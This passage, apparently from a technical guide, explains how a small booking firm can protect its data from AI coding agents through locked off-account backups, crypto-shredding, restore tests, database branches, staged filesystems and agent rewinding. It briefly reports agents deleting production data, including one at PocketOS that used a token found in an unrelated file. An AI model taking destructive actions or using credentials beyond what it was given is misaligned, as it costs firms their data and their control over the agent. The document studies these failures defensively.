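Ten engineers said that rebuilding projections was slow, and after an accident the rebuild determines how long the website is down. If the booking firm stores three events per booking, it adds 1,800 a day, or about 3.3 million in five years. At an assumed 5,000 events a second, a full rebuild would take 11 minutes. An inventory management system in the interviews had 1.1 billion events, which would take about 61 hours at the same speed. One engineer scheduled rebuilds for weekends, but a firm recovering from an accident can't wait for one. Others rebuilt only the projection they needed or moved old events to a separate stream. Snapshots also help, but if faulty code produced a snapshot,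 the firm has to discard it and start from an older one.

Projections can also lag behind the events. A customer who makes a booking and returns to the list may book again because the program hasn't updated the table yet and her booking isn't shown. Programmers make a similar mistake when they use a projection to decide whether a slot is free, since the table may be missing a recent booking. Four engineers avoided the delay by storing the event and updating the projection in one database transaction. This limits how much traffic a system can handle, but the booking firm's 25 bookings an hour would be well below that limit.

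Thirteen of the 25 engineers said that thinking in events was completely different from thinking in current state. One said that "getting people to understand eventual consistency is the biggest hurdle", referring to the delay between an event and its appearance in a projection. Several also found the available tools immature.

### Do coding agents make it cheaper?

If an agent writes most of a firm's code, the firm might care less about how long people take to learn a method. The evidence on this is anecdotal. May, whose employer requires him to use Claude Code, said on Talk Python that it generally did a great job in his event-sourced service, while two neighbouring services took more explanation and work. He attributed this largely to dividing the program into small slices, each containing the code for one feature, so that the agent had to read perhaps five files instead of a hundred.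 A conventional program can have the same structure. May also wrote the event-sourced service, so he presumably knows it better than the others and can more easily give good instructions for it.

May's verdict on AI was mixed because it had sometimes made him much more productive and sometimes brought down the live system. He also described trials by two event-sourcing specialists, Martin Dilger and Adam Dymitruk, who recorded a conversation with a client, had AI turn it into a diagram of events, and generated code from the diagram. May recalled that this got them 80 or 85% of the way in hours. The remaining part might contain the hardest work, and a trial with a new program doesn't test how well the method handles changes to event formats three years later.

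Smits argues that the old drawbacks of event sourcing have become advantages. Ever-growing storage gives the firm a complete record of what its agents did, and because the firm has to support old formats, agents can still read old events. He used to advise caution but changed his mind after two years of daily work with coding tools. He offers no measurements, though, and a firm has to maintain the storage and support the old formats whether or not they are useful. An agent can probably write an upcaster in minutes, but someone then has to check that it converts every old event correctly, including those from a year when the firm did things differently. A mistake could quietly change thousands of bookings at the next rebuild.

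### Erasing a person from a permanent record

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people ask a firm to erase their personal data. The right has exceptions, for example when another law requires the firm to keep a record. If Mr Ortiz makes such a request and no exception applies, his request conflicts with a policy of never deleting events, because event 1 contains his name and phone number.

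Two of the systems that Overeem and colleagues studied dealt with this by removing or anonymizing personal details in old events, which required rewriting their logs. A third, an identity management system, kept personal details in a separate store and added them when it read the events. After an erasure, it filled in default values instead.

Another remedy is to encrypt each person's details with a separate key and destroy the key on request, a method known as crypto-shredding. The firm creates a key for Mr Ortiz when he first books and uses it to encrypt his name and phone number in every event. When he asks for erasure, the firm deletes the key. The log still shows that somebody had an appointment on Friday at 16:00, but nobody can read who it was. Deleting the key also makes his details unreadable in copies of the log, including backups that nobody can alter. Arc42 recommends a drill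 to confirm that the person's data can't be recovered from the log, the snapshots or the projections, which are easy to forget and may contain the name in readable form.

Regulators have not said clearly that destroying a key counts as erasure. The closest guidance is *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, adopted in final form in July. The EDPB (2026) explains that nobody can alter or remove a single blockchain transaction without creating a detectable inconsistency. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the board accepts that deleting a key makes encrypted data unintelligible, but only until someone can break the encryption. It therefore advises against putting even encrypted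 personal data on a blockchain, and it doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to erase data. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, complains that the guidelines don't settle when encryption counts as effective anonymization.

The guidelines apply to an ordinary event log only by analogy, and the analogy may not help the booking firm, because it controls its own log and could rewrite it. A regulator might reasonably ask why it didn't. A separate store for personal details, like the one in the identity system, is closer to the board's recommendation to store such data off the chain and erase it there.

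Conventional databases have this problem too, because their backups also contain personal data. In February, the EDPB (2026) reported that some of the 764 organisations reviewed relied on ineffective anonymization instead of deletion. CADE's *EDPB report highlights gaps in implementation of the right to erasure* notes that organisations also had difficulty deleting data from backups.

Crypto-shredding creates a new danger when agents can access the keys. A typical key is 32 bytes, so the keys for 20,000 customers total only 640 KB. An agent that deletes this table makes every customer's name and phone number unreadable throughout the log and all its backups. The firm would still know that it had 3,000 upcoming appointments, but not with whom. Keeping personal details in a separate store carries much the same risk, except that the store's larger size would make the loss obvious.

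The firm therefore needs backups of the keys, but a backup also preserves the keys of people who have asked for erasure. The firm can keep each backup for a fixed period, such as two weeks, so that an erasure becomes final when the last backup containing the key expires. The period has to be short because the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay. The firm should also keep a list of the customers whose keys it has deleted, identified by customer number and stored apart from the keys, and delete those keys again after any restore. An agent may need to use keys to read a customer's phone number, but it doesn't need to delete them, so the firm can leave deletion to a separate program that handles one request at a time.

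If an agent deletes the keys anyway and no backup exists, the projections may still contain the names in readable form. The firm should copy those names before doing anything else. Rebuilding the bookings table would repair most other damage, but here it would replace the last readable names with blanks.

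## Backups that an agent's credentials cannot delete

Database logs, event logs and customers' encryption keys all need a copy that survives the loss of the original. Once a firm lets agents near its live systems, it can rely on a backup only if no credential within an agent's reach can delete it. This includes credentials that nobody gave the agent. The agent at PocketOS, for example, used a token it found in an unrelated file. A firm that runs agents on a programmer's laptop should assume that the agents can use every token, password file and open login on it.

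### Where to keep the copy

The most convenient backups are often stored with the data they protect. According to Railway's guide to backups, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. These backups are still useful if an agent drops a table, because the volume is intact.

A copy elsewhere in the same account can survive the loss of the volume, unless the provider deletes it along with the original. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he hadn't known that deleting a managed database at AWS also deletes its backups. He now exports each night's backup to S3 as files that don't depend on the database or on Terraform, so another `terraform destroy` wouldn't delete them. But an agent with his full access still could, because the files are in the same AWS account. He works alone and didn't want the extra work of running a second one.

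Code Spaces, a company that hosted source code, had to close in 2014 because one login controlled both its data and its backups. It had advertised a "full recovery plan", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Code Spaces Demise Exposes Cloud Security Failings*. Dissent (2014), in *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand*, reproduces the company's closing notice. An intruder got into its Amazon control panel and demanded money. Code Spaces changed its passwords, but the intruder had already created spare logins and began deleting things, without needing access to the machines themselves. By the time the company regained control, it had lost all its disk snapshots, S3 buckets and machine images, including some or all of what it called its offsite backups.

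An agent is unlikely to plan ahead like this intruder, but it may create new tokens as part of an ordinary job, so cancelling only the token it started with might not stop it.

The booking firm can avoid Code Spaces' mistake by opening a second account for backups, with its own e-mail address and password, and never logging in to it from a machine where an agent runs. The live system then needs only permission to add files to the second account. A safer option is for a program in the second account to fetch the copies with a read-only credential, because the live system then has no access to the backups. An administrator login that manages both accounts may still be able to close either one.

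Keeping the copy at another provider also protects the firm if the first provider makes a mistake or suspends the firm's accounts. The firm still has to check whether its upload key can delete files as well as add them. If it can, an agent on the live server could use the key to destroy the backups.

### Locking a copy until a fixed date

Keeping backups in a separate account doesn't protect them if an agent finds the login for that account. An immutable backup would survive even then, because nobody can alter or delete it until a fixed date. S3 offers this through Object Lock, which AWS describes in *Locking objects with Object Lock*.

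Object Lock works only in buckets (S3's storage folders) that keep the earlier version of a file when someone uploads a new one under the same name. Each version has its own retain-until date. If the booking firm uploads a backup on 5 December 2026 with 60 days' retention, S3 locks that version until 3 February 2027.

If an agent tries to delete the backup by giving only the file's name, S3 returns a success response but only adds a marker that hides the file, and the locked version remains. If the agent tries to delete that specific version, S3 denies the request. The agent could also upload an empty file under the same name. The locked version would remain intact, but a recovery script that always takes the newest version would load the empty one.

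The lock has two modes. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can shorten the lock or delete the file early by including a bypass instruction in the request. AWS's web console includes this instruction by default, so an administrator working there can delete a locked backup without doing anything unusual. An agent with administrator rights could do the same. In compliance mode, nobody, including the account's owner, can shorten the lock.

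Microsoft offers a similar choice in its hosting service, Azure. A new retention policy starts unlocked so the customer can test it, and Microsoft recommends locking it within about 24 hours.

| Setting | Who can shorten the retention | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, governance mode | Users with the bypass permission | Users who may set retention dates |
| AWS, compliance mode | Nobody | Users who may set retention dates |
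| Azure, unlocked policy | Users who may edit the policy | Users who may edit the policy |
| Azure, locked policy | Nobody | Users who may edit the policy, up to five times if it covers a whole container |

Compliance mode or a locked Azure policy is the safer choice for backups that an agent must not be able to delete. Cloudflare's *Bucket locks* describes a feature that also blocks deletion, but customers set it up with a token that can edit the bucket's configuration. A firm using this feature should keep that token away from its agents.

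The drawback of a strict lock is that nobody can correct a mistake. Suppose someone sets the firm's retention to ten years instead of 60 days and notices after 60 nightly backups of 5 GB each. The firm then has to store 300 GB for ten years, which would cost about $250 at Backblaze, a storage company with a similar lock. The same mistake with 10 TB of video would cost over $8,000. The only remedy in Backblaze's *What is Object Lock?* is to close the account, which is also the only way out of AWS's compliance mode.

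An agent allowed to set or extend locks could make this mistake too. On S3, the firm can prevent it with a rule that caps the retention period, for instance at 90 days, and can test its settings in governance mode first. AWS's separate backup service has a lock with a grace period, during which the customer can still change it. AWS states that once the period ends, not even AWS can alter the lock while it protects any backups.

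AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (September 2026) announced a more flexible lock. The customer places an event hold on a file and chooses how long the file stays protected after someone releases the hold, such as 60 days. If an agent released every hold by mistake, the firm would still have 60 days to notice. With an older feature, the legal hold, protection ends as soon as someone removes the hold. If nobody remembers to release an event hold, however, the firm keeps paying for old copies.

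None of these locks is absolute, because a provider can delete locked files after the customer closes the account. Backblaze once required customers to delete their files before leaving, which was impossible if the files were locked, so it worked on a way to delete locked files after an account had closed. Someone who can close the account might therefore be able to get the backups deleted, and the firm should guard that login as carefully as the backups. The firm also has to keep paying. Microsoft warns that if a customer doesn't pay, its ordinary contract terms on keeping data apply even to locked files, so the firm could lose its backups if the credit card on a forgotten account expires.

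### Railway's 48-hour delay

A provider can protect customers who have no locked copy by waiting before it carries out a deletion. Until April 2026, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its dashboard, but it immediately carried out a volumeDelete request sent through its API, the interface that programs such as agents use. Abdelwahab writes that Railway now waits 48 hours in both cases and also delays deleting the backups. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway employee confirmed to a customer that the API now had the same grace period.

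PocketOS noticed its loss well within 48 hours, so the new rule would probably have spared it most of the outage. The delay is less useful for data that people rarely look at. Suppose an agent at the booking firm deletes a storage volume containing old invoices at 18:00 on Friday. The website keeps working, so nobody notices. The grace period ends at 18:00 on Sunday, and on Tuesday the accountant looks for an invoice that no longer exists. To benefit from the delay, the firm needs an alert for every pending deletion and someone to read it, even at weekends.

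Google writes that companies commonly choose delays of 15, 30, 45 or 60 days. In its experience, people report or detect most hijacked accounts and damaged data within 60 days, so it sees little reason to wait longer. Google also describes "lazy deletion", where the storage provider keeps deleted data for up to a few weeks after the customer's program loses access to it. The hidden snapshot that AWS found for Grigorev may have been similar. Lazy deletion can be expensive if customers store a lot of short-lived data, and it can conflict with a promise to erase data quickly.

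### How often to copy and how long to keep

Nightly copies limit the booking firm's loss to about 600 bookings. The true limit is slightly higher because a backup takes time. If the 02:00 copy reaches locked storage at 02:30 and an agent deletes everything at 02:29, the firm has to use the previous night's copy:

most bookings lost = bookings per hour × (hours between backups + hours to finish one)

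With half an hour to finish, this is 25 × 24.5, or about 612.

The firm must also keep backups for longer than it takes to notice damage. Suppose an agent corrupts some customer records on 1 October and the firm finds out 40 days later, on 10 November. If the firm keeps backups for 30 days, its oldest copy is from 11 October. Every copy contains the corrupted records, so the firm can't restore the correct ones even if the backups were locked.

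The firm needs the copy made at 02:00 on 1 October, and it needs that copy to exist until the repair is finished:

retention > days to notice + days between backups + days to repair

If the repair takes three days, the firm needs 40 + 1 + 3 = 44 days, so 60 days would leave some margin. By November the firm has taken 24,000 more bookings, so it would copy back only the damaged records.

Some backup schedules keep old copies but leave large gaps between them. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly backups for 27 days and monthly backups for 89 days. Forty days after an agent damages data, a customer using all three schedules would have only monthly backups from before the damage. The most recent of these could have been made almost 30 days before the damage, and it would be missing up to 18,000 bookings made in between.

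Google Music suffered from both problems in 2012. On 6 February, the first run of a new version of a program for removing deleted songs also removed songs that users still had. Google found the cause only after a user complained on 6 March. The program had wrongly removed about 600,000 tracks belonging to 21,000 users. Google still had tape backups of 436,223 of them, but the program had deleted the other 161,000 or so before anyone backed them up. Most of those were shop-bought or promotional tracks that Google could replace, and it had users' devices upload the rest again.

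A firm that notices damage sooner can manage with shorter retention. Google relies on three layers of protection: soft deletion, backups, and regular checks for damaged data. Gmail's checks find inconsistencies within 24 hours. Google admits that most small teams can't afford to build such a system, but the booking firm could run a few simple queries every night. Google also suggests an alert when the total deletion rate reaches ten times its 95th percentile, the level it stays below 95% of the time. If the firm's 95th percentile is 40 cancellations a day, it would get an alert at 400, which would catch an agent that cancels 3,000 bookings but not one that cancels 30.

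### What the storage costs

If a compressed backup of the booking firm's database takes up 5 GB, sixty nightly copies take up 300 GB. Backblaze's *B2 Cloud Storage Pricing* lists storage at $6.95 per TB for 30 days, with the first 10 GB free, and Backblaze doesn't charge extra for locking files.

| Copies kept | Storage | Monthly cost at Backblaze |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly for 60 days | 300 GB | $2.02 |
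| Hourly for 7 days, then nightly up to day 60 | 1,105 GB | $7.61 |
| Hourly for 60 days | 7,200 GB | $49.97 |

The middle option suits this firm best, because it limits a sudden loss to about an hour of bookings and lets the firm repair damage found after 40 days. Each file can have its own lock period, so the firm would lock most hourly copies for a week and one copy a day for 60 days.

Storing the 300 GB in S3's standard class would cost about $6.90 a month in Amazon's Virginia region. The firm could save up to 40% by using Standard-IA, a class for rarely read files. Since July, customers have been able to move backups to that class on the day they create them (AWS, *Amazon S3 removes 30-day minimum for transitions to S3 Standard-IA*, 2026).

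Moving the data may cost more than storing it. AWS's *Amazon S3* price page lists no charge for copying between buckets in the same region, even to another account. Sending data to another provider is free for the first 100 GB a month, then costs $0.09 per GB from Ireland. Nightly copies total 150 GB a month, so the booking firm would pay between $4.50 and $13.50, depending on how much of the free allowance its website uses. Hourly copies would total 3,600 GB and cost over $300 a month. A firm that wants hourly protection at a second provider would do better to send only the changes, for example by archiving its database log there.

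Locked copies also keep the personal data of customers who have asked for erasure, which is another reason not to lock them for years.

### GitLab's missing backups

Locking a backup doesn't help if the backup file is empty. GitLab, another company that hosts source code, discovered this in January 2017 and described it in *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017). An engineer repairing a broken replica meant to empty the replica's data directory but emptied the main database's instead. The engineer noticed within a second or two, but about 300 GB had already been deleted.

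GitLab had scheduled a nightly export to S3, but the bucket was empty. The exports had failed because the export program was for PostgreSQL 9.2 and the database ran 9.6. The program sent error messages by e-mail, but the receiving server rejected them because GitLab hadn't set up the required authentication. GitLab used disk snapshots for its file servers but hadn't switched them on for the database servers, because it assumed its other backups were enough. The replica was also empty because the engineers had wiped it during the repair.

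GitLab recovered with a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take about six hours earlier to fill a test database. The snapshot before that was almost 24 hours old. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test system used slow disks. GitLab lost an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. It found that nobody had tested the backups because nobody had been responsible for doing so.

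No agent was involved, but an agent could easily cause the same failure. If it upgrades the database but not the export program, the website keeps working while the backups stop. The locked copies then expire one by one. If the backup program has to report its own failure, the alert may never arrive, as happened at GitLab. It is safer for a separate program to check each morning that a new backup file exists and is about as large as yesterday's.

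### Restoring a copy every night

The only way to know a backup works is to restore it. Grigorev automated this after his accident, as he explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. At about 03:00 a scheduled program creates a new database from AWS's nightly backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program runs a simple query, such as counting the rows in one table. It then stops the new database, so he pays for storage but not a running server, and deletes the copy restored the night before. If the live database fails, he has a recent copy ready to start.

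This routine tests the automated backup, which AWS deletes along with the database. The export in S3 should survive. Grigorev uses a script to turn the exported files back into a database so he can experiment with real data on his own computer. The booking firm's nightly test should restore the locked copy, because the firm will need that copy if an agent deletes everything else. Backblaze lets customers download three times the amount they store without charge, so restoring 5 GB every night would be free.

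Counting rows can also miss serious damage. The count would be the same if an agent had moved every booking by an hour, and the query succeeds even on an empty table, returning zero. The firm could compare the count with the previous night's, check that the newest booking is less than a day old, and look up a few past bookings whose details it knows. It should also time the whole restore to see whether it can meet its recovery time objective.

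The test deletes a database every night, so if someone changes a name in the script, it could delete the live one. The firm can prevent this by running the test in the backup account with a credential that has no access to the live database.

Google recommends running such tests continuously and raising an alarm when no report of success arrives. In 2011, Gmail lost some users' data and Google had to restore it from tape. Google had simulated such a restore several times, so it could estimate how long the job would take, and it restored more than 99% of the data within its estimate.

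### What a database backup leaves out

A firm that loses everything except a copy of its database may still be unable to reopen. Code Spaces lost its machine configurations as well as its data. The booking firm's backup list should include uploaded files, source code and infrastructure definitions, along with less obvious items.

Grigorev's trouble started when he left his Terraform state file on an old computer. He has since moved it to S3, so it no longer depends on one computer. If an agent can write to a state file in S3, a firm should keep old versions of the file and copy them to the backup account.

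The firm also needs to back up its secrets, such as the passwords and tokens its program uses to reach the payment provider. Hosting companies often store these in a project's settings, so an agent that deletes the project may delete them too. If the backup contained a readable list of them, anyone who obtained it could also get into the firm's other accounts. The firm can encrypt the list and keep the key in a password manager that no agent uses.

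If the backups are encrypted, the firm should keep a second copy of the key, as it does for customers' keys, because locking a backup against deletion doesn't help if nobody can decrypt it. This copy should be stored outside the bucket that holds the backups, perhaps on paper in a safe, because otherwise anyone who can read the bucket could decrypt them. The nightly test should use the second copy, or someone should at least try it now and then.

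Finally, much of a small firm's data is in software it rents, such as its calendar, mailing list and customer support system. The firm can export this data on a schedule and lock the files like any other backup. Google distinguishes backups, which a company can load back into an application, from archives, which it can't. Many exports are closer to archives. A spreadsheet of 3,000 calendar entries contains every appointment, but when the firm loads it back, the calendar may give the entries new identifiers that the booking database doesn't recognize, and may send 3,000 customers another invitation.

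## Letting agents work on a copy

Backups help a firm after an agent has damaged live data. A firm can also give the agent a copy of the data to work on and bring back only the changes that pass a check. In the offline rebuild of the Replit accident, a separate test database was enough to protect the live records. But some jobs, such as cleaning up duplicate customer records, need the real data, and copying a whole database for every job would be slow.

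### How copy-on-write works

A branch is a writable copy of a database that shares unchanged data with the original. A database stores data in fixed-size blocks, and a new branch is little more than a list of pointers to the original's blocks. When an agent changes a row on the branch, the system writes a new version of the block containing that row for the branch and leaves the original block unchanged, a technique called copy-on-write. Discarding the branch removes only the new blocks.

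Suppose the booking firm's database is 10 GB, stored in 8 KB blocks, and an agent moves 3,000 bookings on a branch. Even if every booking is in a different block, the branch stores only 3,000 × 8 KB = 24 MB for the bookings, plus some index changes. In *Git4Data* (2026), Gou, Zhang and colleagues measured the saving on a 100 GB table in MatrixOne, a database most of them help develop. Branching the table took 0.20 seconds and 314 KB of storage, while an ordinary copy took 115 seconds and 34 GB.

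Products differ in how a branch shares data with its parent. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) explains that Neon marks a position in the write-ahead log, and the branch uses the parent's history up to that point. Xata shares blocks of storage underneath an unmodified PostgreSQL. Dolt, a database modelled on git, arranges the data as a tree and copies only the parts that lead to a changed row.

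A branch is not a backup, because it shares blocks with the original. If an agent destroys the storage that holds those blocks, the branch loses them too.

A database without branches leaves an agent with worse options. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), which describes a small database that runs inside a web browser, lists three: restoring a snapshot of everything after each failure, copying some rows into a scratch table and reconciling them by hand, or keeping its own undo log. The agent could also use a long transaction and cancel it if necessary, but this forces the database to retain old versions of rows and can't keep several alternatives open for comparison.

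### One task from branch to merge

Ang and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds loyalty tiers to a company's customer records. The agent creates branch B1 and adds an empty tier column there. From B1 it creates B2, where it assigns each customer a tier based on past payments. Test queries show that almost everyone is in the lowest tier, but the live data is unaffected because the assignments exist only in B2. The agent returns to B1, creates B3 and assigns the tiers again with new thresholds. This time the tests pass, so the agent merges B3 into the main database and deletes the other branches.

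A small firm would do well not to let the agent merge its own branch. A person or a separate program can compare the branch with the original to see how much changed. If the agent's job was to combine 40 duplicate customer records and the comparison shows 3,000 cancelled bookings, the firm can discard the branch without working out what went wrong.

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks, or two and a half times as many rollbacks per branch. The paper doesn't give the period or the number of users, so the ratios may partly reflect how many agents were using Neon.

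### Fast branches or fast queries

Ang and colleagues tested how well databases handle such use. Their benchmark covers five kinds of work, from software development to a simulation with 1,000 branches. No system finished all five within the two-hour limit for each.

Neon starts a separate database server for each branch, which keeps queries fast. But creating a branch took about 25 times as long as in Dolt, and switching to one took about 1,500 times as long. Dolt runs all its branches on one server and creates them almost instantly, but its reads were between 5 and 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Some of the difference came from the test setup, because Neon ran as a cloud service and Dolt ran on a server the researchers rented. Neon's service also allowed only 20 live branches at a time.

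In *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), Ang, Huang and colleagues conclude from these results that today's branchable databases do not support agents' workloads. That conclusion is fair for an agent that explores thousands of possibilities, but too broad for a firm of ten people. The booking firm might have five branches open on a busy day. When only one branch was in use, the number of other branches did not affect read speed in either Neon or Dolt.

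The trade-off may not last, either. When Gou and colleagues ran their own version of the 1,000-branch simulation, MatrixOne finished in 400 seconds, while Dolt had not finished after two hours. MatrixOne is their own product, but the result suggests that a database can offer many branches without making queries unusably slow.

### Staging changes to files

Database branches don't protect files. Zhong and colleagues, who also collected the 290 reports of file accidents, built a Linux filesystem for this called YoloFS. It stages an agent's changes, holding them apart from the real files until someone commits them.

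YoloFS puts the agent's changes in a separate store. The agent works as usual, and its programs read the changed files as if the changes were real. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot, and YoloFS keeps the abandoned version in case going back was a mistake. When the job is done, the user reviews the overall changes and commits or rejects them, since the agent is not able to do either. Because reading a password can't be undone, YoloFS also asks the user before the agent opens files in places the user has not yet approved.

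Programmers already use git for some of this, but git skips everything outside the project and any files its user has told it to ignore. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. They used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and did not tell it to look for problems. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in eight tasks.

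In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for a normal part of deployment. The other two replaced settings files. YoloFS still had the originals, so a user could have rejected the changes. The tests involved no human reviewers, though, and the projects had at most 41 lines of code. A person reviewing 300 changed files might well miss a replaced settings file.

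The staging did not hinder ordinary work. On 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying a file, the agent succeeded in 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. The agent needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 times without it. In a longer test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary filesystem except for 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

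YoloFS can't stage a change to a database on another machine. If the agent sends a DELETE command over the network, the rows disappear immediately, so an agent that works on both files and a remote database also needs a database branch.

### Rewinding the agent along with its work

An agent's context is the text it works from, including the user's instructions, its own earlier commands and their results. If a firm restores the files but not the context, the agent may rely on work that no longer exists. If the firm restores only the context, the agent's changes remain in the files, but it has no record of making them.

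*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the context and the project's files together each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context from that point and adds the note. The researchers tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, then removed one part at a time.

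| What the system did | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding; the agent carried on | 62.2% |
| Restored files and context, and added the note | 87.8% |
| Restored files and added the note, but kept the current context | 65.9% |
| Restored the context and added the note, but left the files as they were | 43.9% |
| Restored files and context without a note | 51.2% |

Rewinding only the context was considerably worse than not rewinding at all. Rewinding without the note was also worse, probably because the agent tended to repeat its mistake.

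In one task, the agent had to repair an astronomy library and then catalogue a set of images. Six of the image files were deliberately broken test cases that had to stay unchanged. The agent ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. An agent that carried on made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that started over got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library, and it failed in 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs and used the correct setting.

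The agent got unusually good feedback on these tasks because a checker reported the first requirement the agent had missed after each attempt. A firm cleaning up customer records has no such checker, and an agent that has corrupted a table without triggering an error has no reason to rewind. The gain was also smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test designed by other researchers, where the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%.

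Current tools vary in what they restore. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both, so a user who restores only one can leave the two mismatched. Another agent, Hermes, does not restore files larger than 10 MB, which could easily include a small firm's database file.

Running programs need to be copied as well as files. Ang, Huang and colleagues describe an agent that uses a Python program to try out new table designs. If the agent branches only the database, the program still has the old design in memory, but if it branches only the program, all its experiments change the same database.

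Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to saving files and running programs together. *DeltaBox* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) restores both in an average of 1.86 milliseconds. *Planarian* (2026) describes another system that saves both and works with different agent harnesses.

Even after a firm fully restores its own systems, the server that runs the model can still hold text the agent has discarded. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) shows that this can happen when the server keeps its stored calculations about the conversation to save time. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, report that this leftover text changed a protected decision in 25 of the 63 cases examined, and that rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case. They expect the problem mainly where a server keeps one long session open, so a firm that runs its own model should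 start a new session after a rewind.

### Merging while customers keep booking

Accepting a branch is harder than rejecting one, because the live database has changed since the branch was created. Suppose a hair salon wants its Friday appointments to start an hour later. An agent makes the change on a branch at 13:00, and the firm approves it at 17:00. By then customers have made 100 new bookings across all the firm's clients, and the firm would lose them if it replaced the live database with the branch.

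A three-way merge avoids this by comparing the live data and the branch with the data as it stood when the agent created the branch. If only one side has changed a row, the merge keeps that change. If both sides have changed it differently, the merge reports a conflict. Here are three bookings with the same stylist:

| Customer | Hour at 13:00, when the agent branched | Live database at 17:00 | Agent's branch | Result |
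|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Ortiz | 14:00 | 14:00 | 15:00 | 15:00 |
| Ms Lind | 10:00 | 12:00 | 11:00 | Conflict |
| Ms Weber | No booking | 15:00 | No booking | 15:00 |

Ms Lind moved her own appointment while the agent was working. The system that Gou and colleagues built offers three ways to handle such a conflict. FAIL stops the merge, SKIP keeps her choice of 12:00, and ACCEPT overwrites it with the agent's 11:00. ACCEPT is clearly wrong here, but SKIP can leave a change half done. Suppose the agent swaps two customers' hours, and one of them has corrected her phone number in the meantime. The system compares whole rows, so it treats the new phone number as a conflict. SKIP then leaves her at her old hour and moves the other customer into the same one. For customer data, FAIL is the safest choice because someone has to review the conflict.

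The merge also doesn't report that Mr Ortiz and Ms Weber now both have the stylist at 15:00 in the table. Each row changed on only one side, so neither counts as a conflict. Programmers have long had the same problem when merging code. *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges* (2018) gives an example in which two versions of a program each add 1 to a number, and the merged program adds 2. Gou and colleagues list the database version of this problem as unsolved. The booking firm can catch its double booking with a database rule against two bookings for the same stylist and hour, provided the merge enforces the rule.

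Many databases leave comparing and merging branches entirely to the customer. Of the production systems that Ang, Durand and colleagues examined, only Dolt had full built-in support for both. A firm using Neon would typically have the agent write its changes as a script, test the script on a branch and then run it on the live database.

### A migration that passes on the branch

A migration, which changes the structure of the tables, is also usually done with a script. Even the merge that Gou and colleagues built works only if both sides have compatible structures.

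Suppose the bookings table stores each stylist's name as text, and the firm wants to use numbers instead. At 13:00 an agent working on a branch writes a script that lists the 12 stylists, gives every booking the matching number and then deletes the name column. All 3,000 future bookings on the branch get a number, and the tests pass.

At 15:00 the salon adds a new stylist, Noor, and by 17:00 eight customers have booked her. The firm now runs the script on the live database. Noor is not on the list, so her eight bookings get no number, and then the script deletes the column that contained her name. The firm no longer has a record of which stylist those customers booked, and it can't recover one from the branch, because the agent created the branch before Noor's first booking.

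The firm would have found the problem by creating a fresh branch at 17:00, running the script there and counting the bookings without a stylist number. At 25 bookings an hour, the live database will receive about 1.25 more during a three-minute test. The script should therefore briefly block new bookings on the live database, repeat the count and stop if it isn't zero. Keeping the old column for a few weeks before deleting it is safer still, because it gives staff time to notice any mistakes.

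### What a branch leaves exposed

A branch protects the live database only if the agent can't access the original. The agent at PocketOS was working in a test environment when it found a token that could delete the live data. A token that creates branches may also be able to delete the original, so the booking firm should have a separate program create each branch and give the agent a password that works only on that branch. The firm should also run the agent on a machine with no credentials for live systems and check whether the copied tables contain any.

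The branch also contains every customer's name and phone number. Ang, Huang and colleagues point out that branching protects the state of a system but doesn't stop an agent from misusing or leaking what it reads. Under the GDPR, the firm may also have to erase a customer's details from any branch it still has, which is a good reason to give branches an expiry date. The firm can replace the real names with invented ones before the agent starts. But a three-way merge would treat the invented names as changes and write them over the real ones, so the firm has to leave those columns out of the merge or bring back only a tested script.

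A branch also doesn't include the firm's accounts at other companies. Ang, Huang and colleagues suggest that those companies would have to offer versions of their own data, or that the firm would have to simulate their replies. Until then, the program on the branch needs test accounts. If the program still has the live payment token, an agent that tests a cancellation on the branch will refund a real customer.

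## Undoing effects in outside systems

Discarding a branch or restoring the database doesn't reverse a refund or recall an e-mail that has already arrived. The payment provider keeps its own record of the refund, and the money is on its way to the customer's bank.

Restoring the database can repeat an outside effect. Suppose the booking firm pays 40 refunds at 10:00, an agent deletes the database at 14:00, and the firm restores the copy from 02:00. The restored database lists the 40 refunds as still owed, so the firm's program pays them again. To prevent this, the firm should stop all outgoing payments and e-mails before it restores the database, and compare its records with the provider's before resuming them.

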